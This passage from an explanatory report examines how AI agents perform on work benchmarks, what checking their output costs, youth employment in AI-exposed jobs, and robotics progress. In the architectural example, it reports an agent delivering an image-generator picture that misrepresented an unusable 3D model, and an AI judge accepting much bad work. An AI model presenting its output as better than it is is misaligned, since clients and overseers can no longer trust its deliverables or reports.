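
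GDPval and RLI differ more in the files and software they involve. Many GDPval products are documents, spreadsheets or slides. RLI projects also include 3D models, animations, architectural drawings and music, often with several files that have to match. To check a video, an agent has to watch it and notice if the sound is late. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures came from agents' inability to check and correct this kind of work. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

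Task length may explain only part of the gap between the models' results on GDPval and the RLI. RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, and the models won less often on longer GDPval tasks. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the RLI did not fall as projects took people longer. In July, the models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some coding and digital art work in minutes that would take a person hours.

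GDPval and RLI also define success differently, and each is stricter in some ways. In GDPval, work that is only slightly worse than the human expert's counts as a loss. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review GPT-5's losing products, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". An RLI evaluator could pass work that was slightly less attractive than the freelancer's if it satisfied the brief equally well. But a missing file can make an entire RLI project fail, while a GDPval product with a mistake can still win if the expert judging it prefers it overall.

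The gap is therefore probably due mainly to the kind of work tested. GDPval is better evidence about well-defined office documents, and the RLI about the much more varied work that people sell online. Neither score estimates the share of all paid work that AI can do, because the RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and GDPval leaves out physical work.

The automation rate also counts a $50 project the same as a $5,000 one. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but the freelancers had charged only $1,720 for those projects, or 1.2% of the total value.

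### Which projects succeed?

In one of the early successes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a simple web visualisation. The project required only code, so the agent didn't have to operate a design program or produce artwork. Mazeika and colleagues note that such projects are a small part of remote work.

A harder project was an architectural redesign. The client supplied a scanned property plan, site photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, furniture layout options, and realistic pictures of a new bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen block without textures. Claude Fable 5 produced a more accurate plan and a more detailed model, but its work was still not good enough for a client to accept.

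The table brings together results for different kinds of work. They come from different tests and dates, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Kind of work | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audio | RLI, 2025 | Agents matched professionals on several projects, such as separating vocals from music |
| Graphic design | RLI, 2025 | Some successes with logos and advertisements |
| Data | RLI, 2025 | Some successes with data collection and interactive charts |
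| Architecture | RLI, July 2026 | Plans became more accurate, but the best model's published example was not acceptable |
| Video | RLI, July 2026 | Animation became smoother, with the same verdict |
| Spreadsheets, including financial ones | GDPval, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 won 45% of comparisons |
| Law | Legal Agent Benchmark, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 scored 13.3% |
| Long professional documents | GDP.pdf, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra met every requirement in 31% of attempts |

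The spreadsheet figure is from The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), the legal figure is from CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review*, and the long-document figure is from Artificial Analysis (2026). The legal score shows how much the grading standard matters in a field where exposure ratings are high. A contract with one invented clause may be useless even if the rest is excellent. The newest version of the legal test has 120 tasks in 24 areas of law and gives no credit for work that invents anything material, even if it meets every other requirement.

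Most of these results predate Fable 5.2, which probably improved most on visual work. Anthropic describes it as its best model for designing physical objects, building 3D scenes and making animations with sound. Earlier agents failed most visibly in these areas on the RLI, so improvement in them would help explain why Fable 5.2 more than doubled Fable 5.1's RLI score.

### Longer and more routine office work

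Many office jobs involve less design than the RLI and much messier information than GDPval. AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis, imitates these jobs with four business projects that each last several weeks. The projects contain 91 tasks, such as writing a board presentation or building a financial model. The agent has to find what it needs among nearly 2,000 files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other.

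When the AA-Briefcase test came out in June, Claude Fable 5 had the best results but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026). Part of the difficulty was that information was scattered across files. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Weaker models often missed relevant files or delivered nothing usable, while stronger ones more often overlooked a requirement.

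By November, Fable 5.2 passed 66.1% of the checks. But an employer usually needs the whole product to be right, and the share of tasks on which it passed every check could be much lower. If a task had ten checks and a model had a 66% chance of passing each, independently of the others, it would pass all ten less than 2% of the time. Even with a 90% chance per check, it would pass them all only 35% of the time. The true share of perfect products should be higher than this calculation suggests, because real checks are not independent. A model that handles a project well tends to pass many of its checks together.

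AA-Briefcase is also easier in one respect than a real job that lasts several weeks. The agent starts each task afresh and doesn't have to build on its own earlier work, so an error in one task can't carry over into later ones.

AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests agents on more routine work: carrying out business procedures across several online programs. In Anthropic's November comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 51.4%. Fable 5.1 had scored 31.4%. The best models still failed almost half of the test, although procedures like these are among the easiest work to describe in advance.

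### How much the set-up changes the score

Artificial Analysis has its own version of AutomationBench, and the choice of version changes both the scores and the apparent rate of progress.

| Model | AutomationBench | AutomationBench-AA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 69% |

On Artificial Analysis' version, Astra improved on Sol's score by less than a sixth instead of more than doubling it. This is probably mainly because AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit, based on the share of each task's objectives that the agent completes without breaking a rule. An agent that enters nine orders correctly but omits the tenth has done most of the work, but someone still has to find the missing order.

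AA-Briefcase combines its checks with comparisons between models to produce an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. These ratings change when the test changes. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reported 1,720 points for Claude Opus 5 in the summer, but the model has 1,653 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. Ratings also depend on how much a model reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 has 1,796 points at its highest reasoning setting and 1,681 two settings lower, a gap that corresponds to odds of about two to one.

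Running a model at higher effort costs more, and developers don't always choose to do it. On GDPval-AA, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have scored lower because it stopped too early.

Changes to the agents' harnesses explain part of the progress on the RLI. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In July, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The testers also added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety reports that this review improved the results, though the published scores don't separate its effect from that of the newer models. The review can't explain why Fable 5 did so much better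 than GPT-5.5, because both models had it.

Even simple instructions can improve a model's work. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files on GDPval contained stray black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert its work to images and look at them. The instruction eliminated the squares and, together with changes to the harness, raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points. A company's results may therefore be worse than the tests suggest if it uses a model carelessly, or better if it builds good software around the model.

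### What the tests leave out

In all these tests, the assignment stays the same. Real clients change their minds, often because they don't know what they want until they see a draft. AI could do worse with these clients than in the tests, since an agent might misread a vague complaint or undo something the client liked. It could also do better, because many clients would explain what was wrong with a first draft if the next one took an hour instead of a week. The RLI leaves out projects that require contact with the client, such as tutoring, or work in teams, such as project management. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on conversations, confidential personal data, a company's own software or extensive unwritten knowledge.

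Some of those omissions matter less when an employer tests models on its own work. Hong found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This result comes from only one organisation, but it suggests that a model can score well on prepared tasks without yet being able to replace a colleague.

The tests also leave out responsibility for errors. If a freelance architect gets a measurement wrong, the client can demand a correction or refuse to pay. A client can't hold a model responsible in the same way, so the business that uses it has to absorb the loss or recover it from the developer. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing products on GDPval as catastrophic, meaning they could cause serious harm if used, for example through a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. An average score counts such a product as zero, the same as one that lost because of minor formatting flaws.

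Someone therefore has to check the work, and so far AI has been a poor substitute for a human checker. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on older models. Using this judge, the Center estimated that GPT-5.5 had completed 17.9% of the projects, but human evaluators put the figure at 6.3%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted far too much bad work. A judge would have had to open the 3D model to notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake, which requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lacked.

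### When does a 40% success rate save money?

Suppose an employer gives every task to an AI first. A person checks the result, and if it isn't good enough, a professional does the task from the beginning. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected cost as

AI cost + checking cost + (1 − success rate) × professional's cost

The average GDPval task took $361 of a professional's time at median wages. Running GPT-5 cost less than $1, but an expert needed 109 minutes to check its output, which cost $86. If the AI costs $1 and succeeds 40% of the time, any saving depends on the cost of checking.

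| Cost of checking | Expected cost per task | Compared with $361 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | $238 | Saves $123 |
| $86 | $304 | Saves $57 |
| $143 | $361 | Breaks even |
| $200 | $418 | Loses $57 |

AI saves money only if running it and checking its work together cost less than 40% of the professional's price. This is why GPT-5 could be 474 times cheaper to run than a professional is to hire, yet reduce the total cost by only 15% at its win rate of 39%. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have raised the employer's total cost by about 11%.

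Cheap projects leave little money for checking the agent's work. Half of the RLI projects cost $200 or less. 40% of $200 is $80, so if running the agent costs $50, only $30 remains for the check. At the GDPval reviewers' average wage, that pays for about 38 minutes. RLI evaluators needed only 11 minutes on average, but they could compare the work with the freelancer's finished version, which a real client would not have. If running the agent costs $150, the employer loses money even if checking is free.

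The formula understates the savings in some ways. A rejected draft may still save the professional some time, and employers already pay people to check each other's work. An employer who knows in advance which tasks the AI can do will also save more. In the example with $86 checks, sending the AI only the 40% of tasks it can do would cut the average cost from $304 to $251, because nobody would spend time checking failed attempts.

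An employer could also repeat the process until an attempt passed. This would cost about $218 on average if each new attempt had an independent 40% chance of success. That assumption is doubtful, because a model that can't operate an architect's software will probably fail again for the same reason.

Mistakes that the checker misses add to the cost. Suppose 3% of failures are catastrophic, as with GPT-5, and the checker misses a third of those. With a 60% failure rate, about six tasks in 1,000 would cause serious harm. If each of these cost the employer $10,000, the average loss would be $60 per task, slightly more than the $57 the AI saved. An employer would have good reason to use the same model for internal slides but not for medical advice, even if its success rate were the same at both.

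## Where is AI used at work, and has employment fallen there?

Employers may not give a task to AI even when it would save them money, and those that do may still keep the same staff. Evidence on whether employers use AI comes mostly from AI companies' records of what their customers do. To study whether employers then cut staff, economists use payroll data and surveys of workers.

### What people use AI for

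Anthropic's Economic Index matches samples of Claude conversations to the tasks in O\*NET, and programming is the most common use. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) classed 34% of chatbot conversations in November 2025 as computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, the share was 46%. Only about 4% of American workers have jobs in this category. People used the chatbot for more than 3,000 tasks, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. The most common of all was correcting errors in software.

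In January 2025, people using the Claude chatbot got help with a task (augmentation) more often than they handed it over (automation), by 56% to 41%. Automation was slightly ahead by August, but augmentation led again by November, by 52% to 45%. Business traffic to Claude is mostly automated because a program usually sends the requests. Office and administrative tasks, such as processing documents and scheduling, grew from 10% to 13% of business traffic between August and November.

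The split also depends on the product. In its June report, Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, its coding agent, had a single human prompt. Delegation will presumably grow as people move from chatbots to agents, but an automated conversation covers only one of the tasks in a job.

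Each AI company has data only on its own customers, who may not be typical of all workers. About 30% of the 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's spring survey worked in computing or mathematics. A company also can't tell when a worker uses a rival's product for another part of the job.

Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey answered by about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected AI to raise productivity and moderately reduce employment over the next three years, but not to lower their prices significantly. If prices don't fall significantly, demand is unlikely to grow enough to protect those jobs.

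### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed study of employment so far is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the β scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

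| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two most exposed groups | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed groups | 100 | 110 |

Employment in the exposed jobs fell 11%, from 100 to 89. The widely quoted 19% is the gap between 89 and 110, the level these jobs would have reached if they had kept pace with the rest. It therefore includes growth that these jobs missed as well as jobs lost. Total employment in the age group fell by about 2%.

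Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. But the gap for young workers is growing. It was 15% by the same measure in July 2025.

The gap comes from hiring, as employers have mostly kept the people they had and taken on fewer new ones. The separation rate for young workers in exposed jobs, which counts both resignations and dismissals, has fallen since 2022, at least as much as in the least exposed jobs.

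How people use AI also seems to matter for employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where Claude mostly automates tasks from those where it mostly assists. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. This difference shrank steadily with age. Assistance was not associated with job losses among the young, and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

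They suggest this is because AI is better at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than at tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. A new accountant has mostly codified knowledge, while one with 20 years' experience also knows which client's figures to distrust. Claude users seem to share this view. In Anthropic's survey, only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

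### Results from other data

*You’re (not) Hired*, a study of government employment records published by the US Census Bureau, compares industries within states instead of occupations. For France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues used administrative records of hiring and departures in *Generative AI* (2026), and Le Monde Informatique gives their figures in *IA générative*. Statistics Canada used its labour force surveys, as CityNews reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

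| Study | Young workers compared | Result since late 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *You’re (not) Hired* | Ages 22–24, by exposure of the industry in each state | Employment fell 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Ages 21–29, by exposure of the occupation | Permanent hires fell 28% in the most exposed jobs and 7.5% in the least exposed |
| Statistics Canada | Ages 15–29, by exposure of the occupation | Hiring rate fell from 3.2% to 3.0% where AI could replace workers, and from 4.0% to 3.3% in low-exposure jobs |

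The Census Bureau also found, using an independent source, that most of the decline came from reduced hiring, which supports the payroll study. The fall in hiring looks even larger in France, at about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations, but departures also fell, by 23% in the most exposed jobs. If firms used to hire 1,000 young people a year and lose 1,000, they would now hire 720 and lose 770. Their young workforce would shrink by 50 a year, rather than the 280 it would lose if departures had not changed. This helps explain how hiring can drop sharply without a clear fall in headcount. Bergeaud and colleagues also found that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

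Fewer departures could even be part of the cause. When fewer people resign, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, which hurts young people without a job the most.

In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell proportionally more in low-exposure jobs, by about a sixth, than in jobs where AI could replace workers. Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased separations, even among young workers. But its age group is much wider than the American ones and includes many teenagers in jobs such as shop work, so a problem limited to recent graduates might not show up in the average.

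Researchers in Sweden found a pattern closer to the American one. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people are faring worse in AI-related fields while employment of older workers rises. It attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. A policy brief from the Stanford institute SIEPR mentions British research that found similar effects on young workers.

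### Unemployment and layoffs

AI use at work has not produced a wave of unemployment. Massenkoff and McCrory, in a study for Anthropic, found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between American workers in occupations exposed to AI and those in unexposed ones, according to a summary by Digital Applied (2026). They also found that 22- to 25-year-olds had become about 14% less likely to find jobs in exposed occupations, but this result was only marginally significant. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, though payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

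However, unemployment is a poor measure of whether firms are hiring less. Statisticians usually assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so graduates who have never had a job aren't counted under any occupation. Others stay at university or take work in a field less exposed to AI, so they don't count as unemployed.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The count is also incomplete because it leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill, which is where the payroll data suggest most of the change has happened.

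It may also include cuts that had little to do with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) places the first redundancies attributable to AI mainly in finance and IT, but warns that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 will probably please investors more by presenting the cuts as an efficiency gain from AI than by admitting the mistake.

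### Why the cause is hard to establish

It is hard for economists to separate AI's effect on employment from other causes because ChatGPT was released in late 2022, when many employers were still adjusting after the pandemic and rising interest rates were making it more expensive for companies to expand. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, add rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States to the possible causes of employment changes in Canada.

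Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in some other respect. The table shows how much lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Occupations made comparable in | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
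| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap by this method, and the gap has kept growing since rates peaked. Education explains about half of it. After all three adjustments, 8 points remain, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true figure could be zero.

The education result has two possible explanations. Employers may have cut back on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, and graduates happen to work in occupations exposed to it. Or AI may be good at precisely the work graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data are consistent with both.

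A general hiring freeze could also produce part of the pattern. Accountants usually start work after university, while many bartenders start at 18, so bartenders aged 22 to 25 are more likely to have been hired before a freeze began. If every employer stopped hiring, the number of young accountants would fall faster than the number of young bartenders, even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, which is good reason to doubt that a freeze explains everything.

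The pandemic complicates the comparison further, because exposed and unexposed occupations were already moving apart before ChatGPT. By November 2022, the relative position of young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level, so the later decline was more than a return to normal. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the study, that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Their sample contains few very small firms and covers only full-time workers. They also found that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring depend heavily on how they set up the calculation.

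AI probably accounts for some of the gap, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Interest rates and remote work alone can't easily explain why the losses are concentrated among young people in jobs where AI automates tasks.

### What has happened to software developers?

AI should have affected employment in software development first, because coding is the most common use of Claude, developers can test the results, and AI now writes much of the code at the leading AI companies.

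The French statistics office, INSEE (2026), found that employment fell over two years in the sectors most exposed to AI, above all computer programming. Over the same period, the value added by programming firms (their sales minus what they buy from other firms) rose in France and the United States. This is what one would expect if AI let each programmer do more work and demand for software grew too slowly to keep as many of them employed. Employment appears to have fallen most sharply among young developers. Digital Applied cites a Stanford estimate that their employment is nearly 20% below its peak.

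In Canada, the hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from above 5% around 2020 and 2021 to 2.5% in the six months before ChatGPT's release, then to 1.9% in the six months before August 2026. Roughly four-fifths of the decline therefore happened before the release. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Statistics Canada study, told the Canadian Press that people often mistake this kind of adjustment for an effect of AI. AI could still be responsible for the later, smaller part of the decline, or for the lack of a recovery.

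Pay has shown little sign of weakening so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers in occupations exposed to AI had generally adjusted the number of young workers rather than their base pay. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income. Companies also tend to avoid cutting salaries because cuts drive away staff they want to keep, so when demand weakens, pay could fall much later than hiring.

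Students have responded faster. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American universities fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026, and graduate programmes have lost 27% of their students over two years, Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). This can't explain much of the current shortfall in employed young developers, since most of the missing undergraduates would not have graduated yet. By 2029 or so it will make the employment figures harder to interpret, because a fall in the number of young developers could mean either that companies don't want them or that fewer people trained for the job.

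The gap between exposed and unexposed young workers also extends beyond software. It remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and when they leave out technology firms.

### What would show displacement?

A fall in employment at firms that adopt AI, compared with similar firms that don't, would be much stronger evidence that AI reduces employment than a comparison between occupations. It would be stronger still if the adopters' output didn't fall, because a firm that loses customers also needs fewer workers. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in headcount between French firms that use AI intensively and other French firms, which counts against large job losses up to early 2026.

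Even this comparison can mislead. Fast-growing firms may be the first to buy AI, and their growth would hide any jobs AI replaced. A firm may also stop hiring before it adopts AI because it expects to need fewer people. And if a company using AI takes business from a rival that doesn't, the jobs disappear at the rival. Researchers would need to follow the same firms from well before adoption and check what happened to their competitors.

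Displacement usually means that people lose jobs they already have, whereas a hiring slowdown affects people trying to enter an occupation. Among experienced workers, the sign of displacement would be a rise in separations in exposed occupations that doesn't occur elsewhere. There is no such rise so far in the American payroll data or the French records, but *Canaries in the Coal Mine* mentions a California study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

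The next economic upturn will provide another test. If high interest rates, trade disputes and pandemic overhiring are the main causes, employers should start hiring young programmers, translators and analysts again once those pressures ease. If hiring recovers for cooks and electricians but not for these young workers, and the gap remains when comparing jobs that need the same level of education, AI will be much harder to rule out as a cause.

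## How soon could AI take over physical work?

The work of cooks and electricians has little exposure to language models, so how soon AI could take it over depends more on how fast robots improve. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily get a computer to match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but could hardly give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

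### Why movement is hard for machines

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent. The old skills work so well that people don't notice how complicated they are, and nobody can write down the steps. This was a bigger obstacle when programmers had to write the rules themselves than it is now that systems can learn from examples.

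But the examples it needs are scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. There is no comparable record of how hard a hand squeezes an egg. *Introducing S1*, from the American robotics company Skild AI, compares possible sources of examples. Data from a person steering a robot by remote control matches the hardware best, but is the hardest to collect in quantity. Video filmed from a person's point of view is plentiful and varied, but it shows human hands, which differ from a robot's gripper.

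Mistakes are also more expensive when training a robot. A model can write a thousand wrong proofs without damaging anything, but the plates a robot breaks have to be replaced. Training in simulation avoids this damage. In Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), simulated robots learned football by playing against recent versions of themselves. However, simulators are less reliable for cloth, liquids and friction, which matter in a kitchen or a laundry.

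An AI doing physical work also has to react quickly enough. GPT-6 Astra lasted only five seconds when it took direct control of a walking four-legged robot, because the robot needed 50 commands a second and the model couldn't reason that fast, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report.

### How much work needs a body?

Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020) that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of wages. The other 63% of jobs, which paid 54% of wages, require at least some work on site.

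Less than 54% of wages, perhaps much less, pays for physical work that needs a robot. The jobs behind that figure also include other tasks. A primary school teacher has to be in the classroom, but mostly to talk to children and keep order. Nurses and site managers spend part of the day on records that a language model could write.

Going by the same figures, jobs that people can do from home pay about 45% more on average than other jobs. An employer saves less by replacing a lower-paid worker, so a robot that can do the work also has to be cheap.

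### What robots could do by late 2026

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. Its best-known result comes from active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. A second model kept track of the overall job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number or length of the trials, or the speed of the line.

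A robot that succeeds 96% of the time is an impressive proof of concept, but it isn't reliable enough for a factory. If attempts are independent, it has less than a 2% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row. O’Shei (2026) points out in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics* that a dropped bracket can stop a whole line, so factories need thousands of cycles in a row without an unhandled error. To have even a 90% chance of 1,000 successes in a row, the robot would have to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

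General-purpose language models can also control robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands in ten household and industrial tasks. The model practiced each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with the notes and code it had written during practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded in every test attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor.

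How well a language model can operate a robot depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that already handles movement.

Across different systems, robots do much better at rough movements than at precise or delicate contact.

| System | Mostly succeeded | Mostly failed |
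| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra with a robot arm | Putting a block in a bowl (19 of 20) | Fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot (2 of 20) |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Unscrewing a light bulb (92%) | Screwing one in (36%) |
| Language models in the humanoid simulation | Walking to a goal (every episode) | Putting a dish in the dishwasher (5 of 90) |

The July 2026 light bulb figures come from Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. A robot can unscrew a bulb despite small errors, but to screw one in it must first line up the thread.

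Skild's S1 model addresses the shortage of data by attempting a task using one video of a person doing it. To test this approach, Skild trained two versions on the same 100,000 hours of data, one prompted with videos and the other with written instructions. On tasks missing from the training data, the video version completed 66% of steps and the written-instruction version completed 9%. In one demonstration, S1 began potting a plant 11 minutes after staff started recording their example.

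The 66% is the average success rate for single steps in Skild's own tests, where a person corrected each failure so that the robot could attempt the next step. At that rate, the robot would finish a ten-step task unaided less than 2% of the time, assuming each step's success was independent of the others. The result is good evidence that robots can learn new tasks from little data, but weak evidence that they can do those tasks unsupervised. With 2,000 practice examples of a new task, the version that took written instructions reached 86%, so practice still works better than watching the task once.

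Moravec's ordering still holds. GPT-6 Astra improved results in number theory that had stood for decades. Two months later, in the humanoid simulation, neither its successor nor any rival model could put a single item of laundry into the washing machine.

But the gap is closing quickly. The robotics company XDOF had language models control real two-armed robots in 16 tasks, attempting each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* had expected that robots would need a sense of touch to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but they learned to do both from hundreds of demonstrations,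 using only cameras.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index. The best system's odds of outscoring a 2024 model doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots. The faster trend covers only three months, however, and the best language model still finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks on real robots. Playground calculates that it would finish nine in ten after another year at the recent pace, or about a quarter at the slower one.

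### Waymo and the years after the prototype

Driverless cars show how long a robot can take to get from a working prototype to a large share of a market. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026, its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). AI still does not dominate taxi driving, 17 years after the project began. Uber reported more than 30 million trips a day worldwide in 2025, including deliveries, so Waymo's total is about 0.2% of Uber's.

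Waymo's safety record is not the main obstacle. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough that a difference this large is convincing, though an independent analysis would be stronger evidence.

Rarer events, such as deaths, are harder to judge. American drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or only about three per 270 million. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than people. Each major change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

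Driverless cars also mishandle unusual situations without hurting anyone. In autumn 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Most human drivers would have understood both situations immediately.

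On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents it called an "imminent hazard to public safety". It had already restricted the company after similar incidents in May, but Waymo's corrections did not work. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its new corrections work. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere else too. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

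Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one is a reason to stop them all, whereas if one human taxi driver ignores a road closure, the others keep working. Shared software also means that every car can receive a fix once engineers have one, though this doesn't always happen quickly. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that one of two safety recalls Waymo issued on the same day in November still had no fix at the end of the month.

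A driverless taxi company can copy its software to a new city in minutes, but it still has to buy cars, hire people to clean and repair them, and build depots and chargers. In California it also needs separate permits to run driverless cars and to carry paying passengers.

Other robots may take less time to develop than Waymo's cars did. A car can kill someone, so it has to be extremely reliable before it can drive alone, while a robot that drops a towel can pick it up again. Waymo also spent most of those 17 years without today's AI models. On the other hand, driving is one task with marked lanes and written rules, while a plumber does dozens of tasks in rooms with different layouts. Robots will probably spread first in warehouses and factories, where the employer can rearrange the building to suit them and keep strangers out.

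### What does an hour of robot work cost?

A robot's price matters less than one might think. According to Nvidia, Skild's software has run on robots that cost $4,000 to $15,000, while conventional customised systems cost $250,000 or more. Suppose a robot lasts five years and works 4,000 hours a year, about two shifts a day. Suppose also that upkeep costs 10% of the robot's price each year, that electricity and a small on-board model cost $1.10 an hour, and that one person watches four robots. Assume that this person and the worker a robot would replace each cost the employer $30 an hour, including benefits.

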